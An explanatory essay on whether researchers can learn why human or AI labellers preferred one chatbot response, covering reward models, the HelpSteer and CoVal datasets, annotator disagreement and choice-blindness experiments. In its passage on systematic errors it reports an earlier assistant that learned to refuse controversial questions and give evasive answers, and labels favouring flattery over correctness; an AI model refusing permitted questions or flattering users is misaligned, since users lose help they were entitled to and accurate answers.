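# Human and AI preference labels: can researchers learn why a response was preferred?

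## What a preference label records, and what it would mean to explain it

A preference label records that a person or an AI system judged one response to a prompt better than another. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these labels by the tens of thousands and use them to train their models to give the kind of answer the labellers favoured. A person who gives preference labels is called an annotator. A language model that gives them is called an AI labeller, an LLM judge (for "large language model") or, if developers have trained it for the task, a generative reward model. The label records little more than the choice itself, but the reasons for that choice matter to anyone who wants to know what a model has learned to aim for.

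Suppose a user asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge. Response A is a single line with the answer "about a week, peeled or not". Response B contains a compliment on the question, a figure of two weeks and five bullet points about containers. The annotator picks A, and a row is added to the dataset with the prompt, the two responses and the letter "A".

The annotator could have chosen A for many reasons. She may have looked the figure up and found that a week is right, or she may know nothing about eggs and like short answers. Perhaps the compliment irritated her. Perhaps she read A, found it fine and clicked before finishing B, or guessed that the company paying her wants concise responses, or pasted the whole thing into a chatbot and copied its pick. These reasons can lead to different choices on the next comparison. If the two figures were swapped, so that the short response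 was wrong, an annotator who checks facts would choose B, while one who likes brevity would still choose A. A model trained on thousands of the fact-checker's labels should therefore behave differently from one trained on thousands of the other annotator's, even though their rows for the egg question are identical.

### From a label to a score

In the standard recipe the labels do not train the chatbot directly. Developers first use them to train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians:

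P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and σ converts the difference between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of about 0.85 gives 70%, since the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3 is 0.847. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to both scores leaves every prediction the same. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of this type at Nvidia, and their best model's scores ranged from −33.50 to 2.654 on a standard test set. A score of −5 from such a model is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

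Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), summed over all the labels. If the model currently gives A a 70% chance of being preferred and the label is "A", the penalty is 0.36. If the label is "B", the penalty is 1.20 and the training step changes the scores more. The adjustment therefore depends on the two texts, which one was preferred, and how probable that result was under the model. The formula does not include the labeler's reason. The fact-checker and the lover of brevity contribute the same term when they choose the same response, and any difference between them can only show up indirectly, through the other comparisons they label.

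The 70% is also ambiguous. Seven of ten annotators might want brevity while the other three want detail, or all ten might each be undecided and lean slightly toward A. Both cases produce the same gap of 0.85.

Richer labels are less help in explaining a preference than one might hope. Wang and colleagues had annotators record how strong each preference was, from "slightly better" to "much better", and multiplied the training penalty by that strength. This made the reward model more accurate, but a strength rating still doesn't give the reason for a preference. They also collected written justifications, which is unusual. Processing the labels then removed information about individual verdicts. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three most similar verdicts, averaged them and rounded the result, so answers of 1, 2 and 3 became a single 2. They discarded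 pairs on which even those three verdicts were far apart, and pairs whose average was zero. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 in the raw verdicts to 0.878 in what remained. This is sensible practice for training a reward model, but a label in the finished dataset may not be any annotator's actual verdict, in which case there is no single person whose reasons would explain it.

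In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), researchers train a reward model on human labels, use it to score a language model's responses, and train the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI supplies the labels and the rest can stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the change as replacing the probability that a human prefers one response with an AI substitute. On at least some tasks, this makes little difference to measured quality. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained models both ways to summarise Reddit posts. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF summaries to those of a baseline trained with neither method 71% of the time, compared with 73% for RLHF, and the difference was not statistically significant. Lee and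 colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Because quality is roughly equal and AI labels are much cheaper, the remaining arguments for human labels matter more, including the argument that people can understand them better.

### Three things "why" can mean

Whether researchers can learn why a response was preferred depends on what they mean by "why". "Why did A win?" can be a question about what caused this particular verdict. It can be a request for a justification, meaning considerations that would make A the right choice whoever chose it. Or it can be a question about which features winning responses tend to share across the whole dataset. People constantly switch between these meanings, and evidence that answers one question may be worthless for another.

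A claim about cause is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. If response B lost because it contained a compliment, then deleting the compliment should have changed the outcome, or at least made B more likely to win. The natural way to test this is an experiment that changes one thing, holds the rest fixed, and looks at the verdict again. Nobody can run that experiment on a verdict a person has already given. A researcher can show altered versions to many similar people and learn what affects annotators' choices on average, which is useful but doesn't explain the original verdict. Several causes may also have worked together, in which case it is a mistake to look for a single reason.

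A justification needs a standard and some facts about the two responses. Wang and colleagues' annotators had a written standard that ranked following the instructions above correctness, and correctness above formatting. Both egg responses address the question, so if one week is the right figure, correctness justifies preferring A. One can establish this without knowing anything about the annotator, and it would be true even if she had chosen by tossing a coin.

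Finding a pattern in preferences requires many labels and some statistics. In Wang and colleagues' data, the response shown second won 41.6% of the comparisons and the response shown first won 36.5%. The researchers suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may favour whatever they read last. The pattern is real under either explanation, but it doesn't show whether quality or reading order caused it. It also doesn't explain any single label, since many first responses won.

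All three answers can differ for one label. In the egg question, the annotator chose A because it was short, the choice was right because A's answer of a week is correct, and the dataset as a whole might still favour long responses.

This matters most when the explanation is a rationale, the text that an annotator or an AI labeller gives as the reason for a label. A rationale is faithful if it names what produced the verdict, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. "A gives the correct storage time" is highly plausible. It is also faithful if it comes from the annotator who checked the time, but not if it comes from the one who wanted brevity and noticed the figure afterwards. Even in her case, the statement about the eggs is true and is a good reason to prefer A. If she believes it was her reason, her rationale is a confabulation, a false account of one's own reasons given in good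 faith. A rationale can also be faithful but implausible. "I was tired and A was on the left" might be exactly why an annotator chose A, but it would persuade nobody that A is better.

Readers can judge whether a rationale is plausible by reading it, but not whether it is faithful, because the faithful and unfaithful versions of the egg rationale consist of the same words. Comparisons of methods do not always separate the two properties. Wang and colleagues mark Bradley-Terry reward models as not interpretable and give their highest mark for interpretability to models that write out a comparison before naming a winner, because these can generate an explanation of their choice. Wanting an explanation is reasonable when a human reviewer has to make the final decision, but the existence of one does not show that it had anything to do with the model's choice.

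### The claim that human feedback is easier to interpret

The belief that human labels are easier to understand than AI labels appears mostly in commercial guides. Labelbox's *RLHF vs RLAIF* (2023) describes human feedback as "easily understood by other people" and infers that it makes AI systems more transparent and trustworthy. Innodata's *What is the Difference Between RLHF and RLAIF?* lists interpretability as a benefit of RLHF and a challenge for RLAIF, on the grounds that human feedback gives "a clear line of sight into the LLM's decision-making process". Neither company offers evidence. Both sell services for both methods, so neither has an obvious commercial motive for the claim.

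Innodata's version also conflates the label with the model trained on it. Even if every annotator's reasons were perfectly clear, they would not be enough to explain the trained model, because it learned from the scores of a reward model, which is itself a neural network. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) notes that in RLHF generally, the training signal comes from an AI model of human preferences, with no human watching at that stage.

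Researchers who compare RLHF and RLAIF tend to focus on cost, consistency and bias instead. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives a common summary, that human feedback is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback is consistent but has a lot. The closest scholarly claim to the vendors' is probably a warning in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) that AI feedback can reinforce its own biases over successive rounds of training, making them "harder to identify and correct". A sustained defence of the vendors' claim is hard to find, and people seem to assume it rather than argue for it.

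One can make a better case for human labels than the vendors do. You can ask a human annotator why she chose A, follow up, show her a variant, and notice when she hesitates. She also shares our concepts. When she calls a response condescending, a reader knows roughly what she means and can check the response, whereas an AI labeller might use the same word while responding to some statistical feature of the text that has no name in English. Her employer can also hold her to account by showing her the guidelines and asking her to defend a verdict that departs from them. A further argument comes from the survey, which models human mistakes as random noise around the true value of a response, with an average of zero. If that were right, the mistakes would average out over many labels, and researchers could learn what people really prefer without asking about any single choice.

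This case deserves to be taken seriously, but it assumes that researchers can sit down with the annotator, and actual labour arrangements make that harder. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, point out that companies do not normally tell the public who produced their preference data. Underpaid crowdworkers have an incentive to hand the task to a language model, and if they do, the labels recorded as human are actually an AI's. Workers also have reason to submit the ratings they expect a largely American or Western employer to want, and the same guess may shape their answers when they are asked to explain a choice. Annotators may not share concepts either, since two people fluent in English can mean quite different things by "harmless". Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues quote an earlier team at the AI company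 Anthropic that mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

The noise argument fails in known cases. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues say this is why an earlier assistant often refused controversial questions and could get stuck giving evasive answers for the rest of a conversation. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes preferred responses that flattered a user's existing views over correct ones. Such errors are systematic, so they don't cancel out as more labels are collected, and the reward model learns them more reliably.

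RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, which companies often keep private. Bai and colleagues argue that even public labels reveal little about the aims of the training, because "no one can feasibly understand or summarize the collective impact of so much information". They instead wrote the aims down as around ten principles in plain English, had an AI labeller use them to judge harmlessness, and kept human labels only for helpfulness. A reader can get through ten principles in a few minutes and object to any of them. Anthropic later made the same argument in a memo to policymakers, which presents goals written in natural language as a way for users and regulators to look into the "black box".

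The argument is strong as far as the aims of training go, but it is a little unfair as a comparison between human and AI labels, because it compares one labeller's instructions with the other's output. Human annotators often have written instructions too, like the ranked criteria of Wang and colleagues, and an outsider can read those just as quickly. An AI labeller also produces more labels than anyone can read. In both cases, we can learn from the instructions what was supposed to count, but not what actually did. Bai and colleagues concede part of this when they write that automating supervision may well obscure decisions. They had the labeller reason in writing to make its verdicts easier to follow, which helps only to the extent that the reasoning is faithful.

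A short principle can leave a lot open. Under one that Bai and colleagues used, the labeller should choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that these virtues can conflict. Someone who reads the principle knows which words the labeller received, but not how the labeller weighs politeness against honesty in a hard case.

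The claim about summarising concerns patterns in the labels. Ten thousand labels are too many for a person to read, but having that many helps statistical analysis. Whether a statistical method could extract a usable summary from them is an empirical question.

The cause of a single verdict is easier to investigate with an AI labeller than with a person, because a researcher can run the same labeller again on an edited input. The vendors' comparisons leave out this advantage. Lee and colleagues used a simple version of this method. The order of two responses can sway a model's choice, so they presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Researchers can test other edits in the same way, for example by deleting a compliment from response B and checking whether the verdict changes. The labeller has no memory of the earlier run unless someone supplies it, while a person shown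 the pair again will remember it. Lee and colleagues also recorded the probability that the labeller assigned to each response. These probabilities would show the effect of an edit that moves A from 70% to 60%, whereas a human annotator would simply choose A both times.

Rerunning detects only the influences that somebody thought to test, and it produces a list of sensitivities, which may or may not add up to anything a person would call a reason. It also requires access to the same model, and Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues note that companies keep changing their commercial systems without announcing it. Still, it lets researchers check an AI labeller's rationale against its behaviour one verdict at a time. With a human annotator, researchers usually ask for her reasons instead. How well that works depends on what annotators write when asked and on how well they know their own reasons.

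## The reasons human annotators write down

Most preference datasets contain no reasons. Anthropic's first public set of human labels records only which response was preferred in each of more than 160,000 pairs. In October 2024 Nvidia released HelpSteer2-Preference, which Wang and colleagues believed to be the first open dataset of general-purpose preferences with justifications from human annotators. Before then, most of the reasons available in bulk were written by AI. For UltraFeedback, released a year earlier, OpenAI's GPT-4 rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts and wrote two or three sentences in support of each rating.

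A company can ask annotators for their reasons in several ways, and the form of the request affects the answer. It can require a sentence or two after each choice, or make the explanation optional and get reasons only from annotators who choose to write them. It can also have annotators score each response on qualities such as correctness and length, or ask them what a good response to the prompt would contain. In the egg example, the annotator might write "A gives the correct storage time", give A five points for correctness and B two, or write the criterion "should say that boiled eggs keep for about a week" and mark it as very important. The written sentence is at least about why she preferred A. The scores don't show how much correctness mattered to her, and she could have written the criterion without seeing A or B.

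### Justifications written to a format

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia collected justifications to make their preference labels easier to interpret and to test whether the text would help train better reward models. For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators scored each response on five qualities, chose a winner and explained the choice in a text box, with little guidance on what to write. The average justification had about four sentences and 483 characters. Annotators had to pick a winner unless both responses were hopeless, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for small differences. Even so, in 7.6% of cases annotators didn't write which response was better, and some of them wrote that the two were equal. The researchers dropped all of these justifications so that the rest would have a standard form. This makes sense for training a model, but it removes the clearest evidence that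 some labels were forced guesses.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) scaled the exercise up to 40,476 comparisons and more than 6,400 annotators, and set stricter rules for the written justifications. Each justification had to fit into one or two sentences, and the average length fell to 215 characters. It had to begin by stating which response was better and by how much. Annotators could not write in the first person, use lists or include the links they had used to check facts.

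Because of the ban on the first person, an annotator who disliked the compliment in response B can't write "the compliment put me off". She has to turn her reaction into a claim about the text, for instance that B contains irrelevant material. She can justify the label this way, but she can't describe what caused it. Nvidia encouraged annotators to search the web, but under the rule about links, an annotator who looked up the storage time and one who guessed it would hand in the same sentence.

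Under the guidelines, annotators were also supposed to consider overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity. In most cases length was not supposed to influence their choice directly, but if two responses seemed tied, they were to slightly prefer the shorter one. A rationale that praises a response for being concise might therefore come from someone who values brevity, or from someone who thought the responses were tied and followed the rule.

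If written reasons contain useful information that the labels lack, learning from them should help a model predict preferences, but it did not when Wang and colleagues tested this with the HelpSteer2 justifications. They trained models to choose between two responses and varied the text that the models learned to produce. A model that learned to write full justifications scored 88.1% on RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, while one that learned to output only the winner scored 90.0%. The researchers suspect that models learn why one response is better more effectively on their own than from people's explanations. They also note that the dataset was small, at about 6,600 comparisons, and that a more structured one might give a different result. A model that learned only the sentence naming the winner, without the elaboration, scored 88.4%,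 so part of the gap may arise because sentences are harder to learn from than a bare choice, whatever the quality of the reasons.

### What keyword counts can show

Because 40,000 justifications are too many to read, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia counted words in them. From the 500 most common words in the earlier justifications, they had picked out those related to one of five qualities. For each quality, they calculated how many justifications contain at least one of its words. "Accurate" and "missing" count towards correctness, "clear" and "list" towards coherence, and "concise" and "detailed" towards verbosity. In HelpSteer3-Preference, 49.4% of the justifications have a correctness word, 49.5% a coherence word and 31.2% a verbosity word.

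The figures for HelpSteer2, the older dataset, are a reason to be cautious about treating these results as measurements of what annotators care about. In 2024 the researchers counted keywords in the HelpSteer2 justifications and also had a language model classify each justification by the qualities it discussed. In 2025 they published a new keyword count for HelpSteer2, using the same list of words.

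| Quality | HelpSteer2, keywords (2024) | HelpSteer2, language model (2024) | HelpSteer2, keywords (2025) | HelpSteer3, keywords (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% | 39.2% | 16.5% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% | 67.7% | 49.4% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 23.6% | 46.5% | 31.2% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% | 17.1% | 9.2% |

The two keyword counts for HelpSteer2 differ by a factor of five for correctness and by a factor of nineteen for coherence, and the later paper does not explain why. Until someone does, the absolute percentages deserve little weight.

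Counting words also misses reasons that are obvious to a reader. The HelpSteer2 guidelines include an example justification for a comparison about photosynthesis. In it, both responses "correctly" answer the prompt, but "the style and formatting of the better response is preferred", and there is a mention of "additional facts". The keyword lists contain "correct", "format" and "fact", but not "correctly", "formatting" or "facts", so a count of whole words finds no matches. The count also seems to produce many false matches. The language model found a discussion of coherence in 30.3% of the HelpSteer2 justifications, while the later count found coherence words in 66.5%. If the language model is roughly right, more than half of those matches are false. This is plausible because words like "list" and "direct" can appear in a sentence about almost anything.

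Even a correct keyword match shows only that the annotator mentioned the quality. "Both responses are accurate, but B is shorter" counts towards correctness, although accuracy didn't distinguish the two responses. Longer justifications are also more likely to include a keyword. Justifications for prompts in languages other than English averaged 144 characters and mentioned every quality less often, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their length. For the same reason, the lower figures in HelpSteer3 don't show that its annotators cared less about correctness than their predecessors. Instructions also affect which qualities annotators mention. Verbosity words are more common for coding prompts (38.0%) than for general ones (31.3%), probably because the researchers had told coding annotators to check whether the code had enough comments.

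Some comparisons are still informative despite these problems. Correctness words appeared in 62.4% of justifications for science prompts and 49.4% of those for general prompts, even though the two groups had almost the same average length, at 223 and 228 characters. Annotators very likely at least write about correctness more when the question is scientific.

Omissions from annotators' justifications are harder to interpret. In HelpSteer2, the language model identified stylistic qualities such as friendliness in 5.9% of the justifications, and agreement with the user's views or imitation of the user's style in 1.4%. Earlier research had found that such qualities substantially influence people's judgements. Wang and colleagues attribute the low percentages to their guidelines, which steered annotators towards substance. They may be right, but the percentages would be the same if friendliness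 still swayed annotators who had learned not to mention it or had never noticed its effect.

### Specific, empty and mistaken rationales

OpenAI has collected reasons in a looser format. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) draws on a study in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts on subjects where values matter. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt by their own preference, ranked them again by what would be best for the world, and explained both rankings in their own words. They could also flag responses as unacceptable.

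One prompt was about whether people should stop eating beef. Response C defended beef as cultural heritage, with Argentinian asados and Indian biryanis as examples. One participant ranked it third because it "gets a bit off-topic with its mentions of several beef-based dishes". A reader can check this reason against the response, which does mention those dishes. Another participant marked all four responses as unacceptable because "we all deserve good things", a reason that could be given for any verdict on any response.

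A rationale can also be specific and wrong. On a prompt about whether illegal immigrants take jobs from citizens, one participant ranked response B first for saying that immigrants "apply for it and provide necessary documents" before getting a job. B is a libertarian argument about free markets that doesn't mention documents, and none of the other responses makes the claim either. The participant had also flagged B as unacceptable, so perhaps they misread it or mixed up the letters. The rationale doesn't justify the ranking, because what the participant praised isn't in the response. But it could still be faithful, because if the participant believed that B made the point about documents, that belief may well be why they ranked it first.

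### Criteria in place of reasons

CoVal consists of criteria. After ranking the responses to a prompt, each participant saw six things a response might do and rated each from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant a response should do it, a negative rating meant it should not, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants on average wanted examples of places that had tried one and did not want any hint that poorer people are lazy.

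Hitzig and colleagues then had language models clean the list. The models removed entries that ignored the instructions, such as "I like this" and "+1", and contradictory ones, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". They also removed entries that were unclear, largely irrelevant to the prompt or too subjective to apply. About 15,000 criteria on 986 prompts remained, an average of 15.4 per prompt. If everyone who saw a prompt rated the same six prepared criteria, about nine per prompt came from the participants themselves, who averaged nearly 17 per prompt. So for many participants, the only recorded criteria for a given prompt are ones that someone else wrote and they rated. The researchers acknowledge that the prepared criteria may have anchored people's answers. The cleaning also removed answers such as "I like this", which are useless as criteria but may have been honest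 and complete accounts of some participants' preferences.

The full version of the dataset keeps criteria from different participants that contradict each other. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out moral and religious commentary and another is to include Islamic context. A shorter version, CoVal-core, has at most four compatible criteria per prompt. The researchers made it by using language models and human review to rephrase negative criteria as positive ones, merge those that overlapped and keep the highest rated.

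Merging changed the criteria for the basic income prompt. One original criterion was that the response take seriously the possibility that a basic income reduces the incentive to work. Another was that it consider a payment that keeps people from starving but doesn't cover all their bills. The core version combines these into one criterion about work incentives, which includes "how subsistence-level UBI designs can preserve incentives". This is a fair summary, but it isn't what either person wrote, and no participant rated it in that form. Someone reading the core version is therefore partly reading a language model's account of the humans' reasons.

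CoVal participants recorded what a response should do, although OpenAI presents CoVal as a record of why people prefer one response to another. Someone can give a 9 to citing evidence right after ranking four responses by their tone. Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the criteria have anything to do with the choices.

### Do stated criteria predict choices?

They first turned the criteria into a score. In the full version, each criterion that a response satisfies adds its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 8 on average adds 16, since the fourth root of 16 is 2, while a criterion that one participant wrote and rated 8 adds 8. The researchers then divide the total by the highest achievable score. In the core version, the score is the share of the criteria that the response satisfies.

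Participants had written their criteria after seeing the original responses, so those responses would not have made a fair test. Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new ones. Each person ranked three responses to each of up to 20 prompts, drawn from a set of 140. One response was the crowd's favourite from the original study. A language model produced the other two by rewriting that favourite, once to work in up to three of the criteria and once to improve only general helpfulness and clarity.

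Participants preferred the response with the higher score in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This held for both new and returning participants. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings into a single ordering for each prompt, scores from the full criteria matched that ordering for 75% of pairs, and scores from the core criteria matched it for 76%.

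Whether 60% is a poor result depends on how often raters agree with each other, since no single score can match two raters who disagree. Hitzig and colleagues plot this agreement on the same chart as their result but don't state the number in the text. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 70% of raters prefer the same response in every pair. Two random raters would then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and a score that always matched the majority would predict only 70% of individual choices. A score that matched the majority in 75% of pairs would predict 60% of individual choices (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). In this example, the criteria would predict a person's choice about as well as another person's choice does.

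That would be a respectable result, but the score pools everyone's criteria, so it describes a pattern across the group. The test doesn't show whether each participant's criteria predict that participant's own choices, and we would need to know this to treat the criteria as that person's reasons. A rewrite that includes the criteria might also be preferred to the original only because a second draft reads better. The headline figures combine this comparison with the one between the two rewrites, which is less affected by this problem.

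The results were also weaker for the original responses, where the full criteria matched the crowd's ordering on 61% of pairs and the core criteria on 58%, even though participants had just read those responses when they wrote and rated the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies, because the original responses varied more widely in score. But wider gaps should have helped, since in the follow-up the higher-scoring response won more reliably when the gap between scores was larger. It is unclear why the figures are lower, but they are arguably the better guide to how well the criteria account for choices between responses that nobody had rewritten to satisfy them.

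### When annotators disagree

A split vote looks the same whether some annotators made a mistake or all of them judged carefully and wanted different things. Researchers can use annotators' reasons to tell these cases apart. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at individual verdicts in the datasets HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, the second of which has four annotators per comparison. After setting aside cases where annotators had at most slight preferences, the researchers found conflicting verdicts in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs. They studied a sample of the conflicting pairs by hand and sorted the causes into ten categories, allowing more than one cause per pair.

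Length was the most common source of disagreement, contributing to 38% of the conflicts in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, prompts with more than one reasonable reading to 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses the factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the recipient's taste. Annotators could disagree about which response is better without having made a mistake.

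Like the systematic errors of Anthropic's crowdworkers, this undermines the idea that disagreement is random noise around a true value, but here there may be no single true value to recover. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored one response higher about as decisively on divisive pairs as on pairs where people agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label. HelpSteer2-Preference filtered out about three in ten comparisons for disagreement before training. Wang and colleagues also prepared a subset with one representative justification per comparison, always from an annotator whose verdict matched the final label, so the subset omits the reasons of annotators who were outvoted.

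The causes of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences* are the researchers' diagnoses, though. When three of the researchers independently classified new examples, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This measure is strict because it requires them to choose the same full set of causes. Still, a researcher who sees a 356-word response next to a 53-word one would probably attribute the disagreement to length, when the annotators might have disagreed about the advice. Annotators' own justifications exist for many of the HelpSteer2 pairs, so researchers could compare their diagnoses with those.

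Different ways of asking about the same responses also produce conflicting labels. HelpSteer2 has both helpfulness scores and direct comparisons, and the difference in scores has a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of preference. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that direct comparisons capture differences too fine for a five-point scale. If so, the scores can't explain those preferences.

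OpenAI's beef prompt has a more extreme case. One participant ranked response C, the defence of beef as heritage, first by personal preference and last for the world. The participant explained the personal ranking by objecting to being given orders, though they were open to advice that came with arguments. For the other ranking, they complained that C "has nothing to do with stop eating meat". An annotator who is asked only which response is better has to choose which of these questions to answer, so this participant could have labelled C better than A or A better than C.

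## Whether annotators know why they chose

A written reason can explain a label only if the annotator knows what produced her choice. In psychology experiments, people often fail to name an influence on their choices and rarely realise they have missed it. These experiments are often summarised as showing that people simply make their reasons up, but the evidence does not go that far.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

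In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known experiment, disguised as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality and explained why. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

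This shows that position influenced the group and that its members didn't report it, but not which of them were wrong. Even if position had no effect, about a quarter of people would have picked the right-most pair, so some of those who picked it may have been right to deny its influence. As with the reading-order pattern in Nvidia's data, we can't tell from the pattern what caused one person's verdict.

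Nisbett and Wilson also proposed that when people explain a choice, they work out what would plausibly lead to it and report that, rather than consulting a record of the process. Their evidence included a study in which 152 students read a passage from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run*, where a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students got a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. The students who hadn't read the description then saw it and predicted almost exactly the effect that the others had reported. Since having the experience made so little difference to the answers, both groups were probably relying on the same idea of how fiction works.

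On this theory, people's reports are often right, because the obvious cause of a choice is often the real one. An annotator who rejects a response for a glaring factual error will probably say so. But the theory also predicts that she'll cite correctness when it had nothing to do with her choice, because it is a plausible reason to prefer an answer. Her reports should be least accurate about influences that few people think of as reasons, such as which response she read last.

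Nisbett and Wilson are more careful about these studies than many people who cite them. They admit that they picked situations where they expected participants to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people turned out no better than the participants'. They accept that participants may have been right that some other factor mattered more, and that the stocking shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also say their studies can't show that people could never report accurately. Participants did fairly well in one study, where most students who watched an out-of-focus film correctly said the focus hadn't affected their ratings.

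*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, objects that the stocking study doesn't test introspection. On this view, introspection is awareness of the decision process itself, while the shoppers had to say what caused that process, which takes reasoning and memory. This may well defend introspection, but it doesn't help much with preference labels, because researchers who ask why a response was preferred want to know what caused the choice. An annotator who is vividly aware of deliberating but wrong about that cause still gives an unfaithful rationale.

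### Swapped photographs

To find out whether a particular person's explanation is false, rather than the average person's, researchers need a case where they know it can't be true. Johansson, Hall and colleagues at Lund University created such cases with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

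Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including the swaps they identified in an interview afterwards raises the figure to at most 26%. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness. The similarity of the two faces made little difference, but people noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose. Of those who missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had tried such a trick on them.

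Most participants then explained why they had chosen the face in their hand. Some of these explanations can't have been true. In the researchers' example, a participant picks a blonde woman, receives the photograph of a dark-haired woman, and says they chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations fit only the original choice, as when a participant holding the picture of a solemn woman says they chose her because she smiled. Many were too general to assign to either face because they mentioned features that everybody has, such as a nose.

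Independent raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between swapped and ordinary rounds. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) repeated the experiment with 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. It compared the wording of 163 explanations of swapped choices with that of 228 explanations of real ones, using word counts and a statistical measure of similarity in meaning, and found very few differences.

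In the 2005 paper, the team raises the possibility that people make up their reasons in ordinary rounds too, so that truthful reports are the exception. The similar wording doesn't establish this. Someone who is holding a photograph and has to say why she likes it will probably describe its good features, whether or not she chose it. If she did choose it, those features may well include the ones that attracted her. But the comparison does show that a reader can't tell from the wording whether an explanation is about a real choice, which is a problem for anyone hoping to check annotators' rationales by reading them.

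The swap also tests attention and memory as much as self-knowledge. A participant might know exactly why she pointed at one face and still not notice, a few seconds later, that she is holding the photo of the other, because people don't normally need to watch for that. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if told to look for them.

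A French team found that people detected swapped choices much more often when an interviewer helped them recall how they had chosen. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with the photographs from the 2006 study. For two of each participant's three swapped choices, they asked for reasons in the usual way and got detection rates similar to the Swedish ones. For the third, a trained interviewer took the participant back through the moment of choosing, asking what she had been seeing, hearing and feeling, and steering her away from general comments and justifications. After this interview, participants detected the swap in 80% of cases.

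Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that we are usually unaware of how we decide but can gain access to the process with the right guidance. Their experiment supports a narrower claim. In the guided rounds, the experimenter returned the photograph face down, so participants recalled the original face during the interview without seeing the wrong one. In the other rounds, they were looking at the wrong face while they explained their choice. Participants could therefore have detected more swaps in the guided rounds because they had rehearsed what the chosen face looked like. And a participant who remembers which face she chose can still be wrong about why. The result is still evidence against the idea that people retain nothing of the original choice that they can report. But using a trained interviewer for every label isn't realistic for a dataset of 40,000 labels.

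### Swapped chatbot responses

In March 2026, Wu, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, tried the trick on the task that annotators do (*Aligning to Illusions*, 2026). Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each participant compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from Anthropic's public dataset. After half of the choices, participants saw a new page with one response, labelled as the one they had chosen as better, and were asked to justify the choice. Four times per participant, the page showed the response they had rejected.

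Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant was asked to compare answers about why people call Lucifer the morning star, and picked the one that explained the connection with Venus. The justification page instead displayed an answer stating that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and sun. The participant praised this claim as "specific and accurate information".

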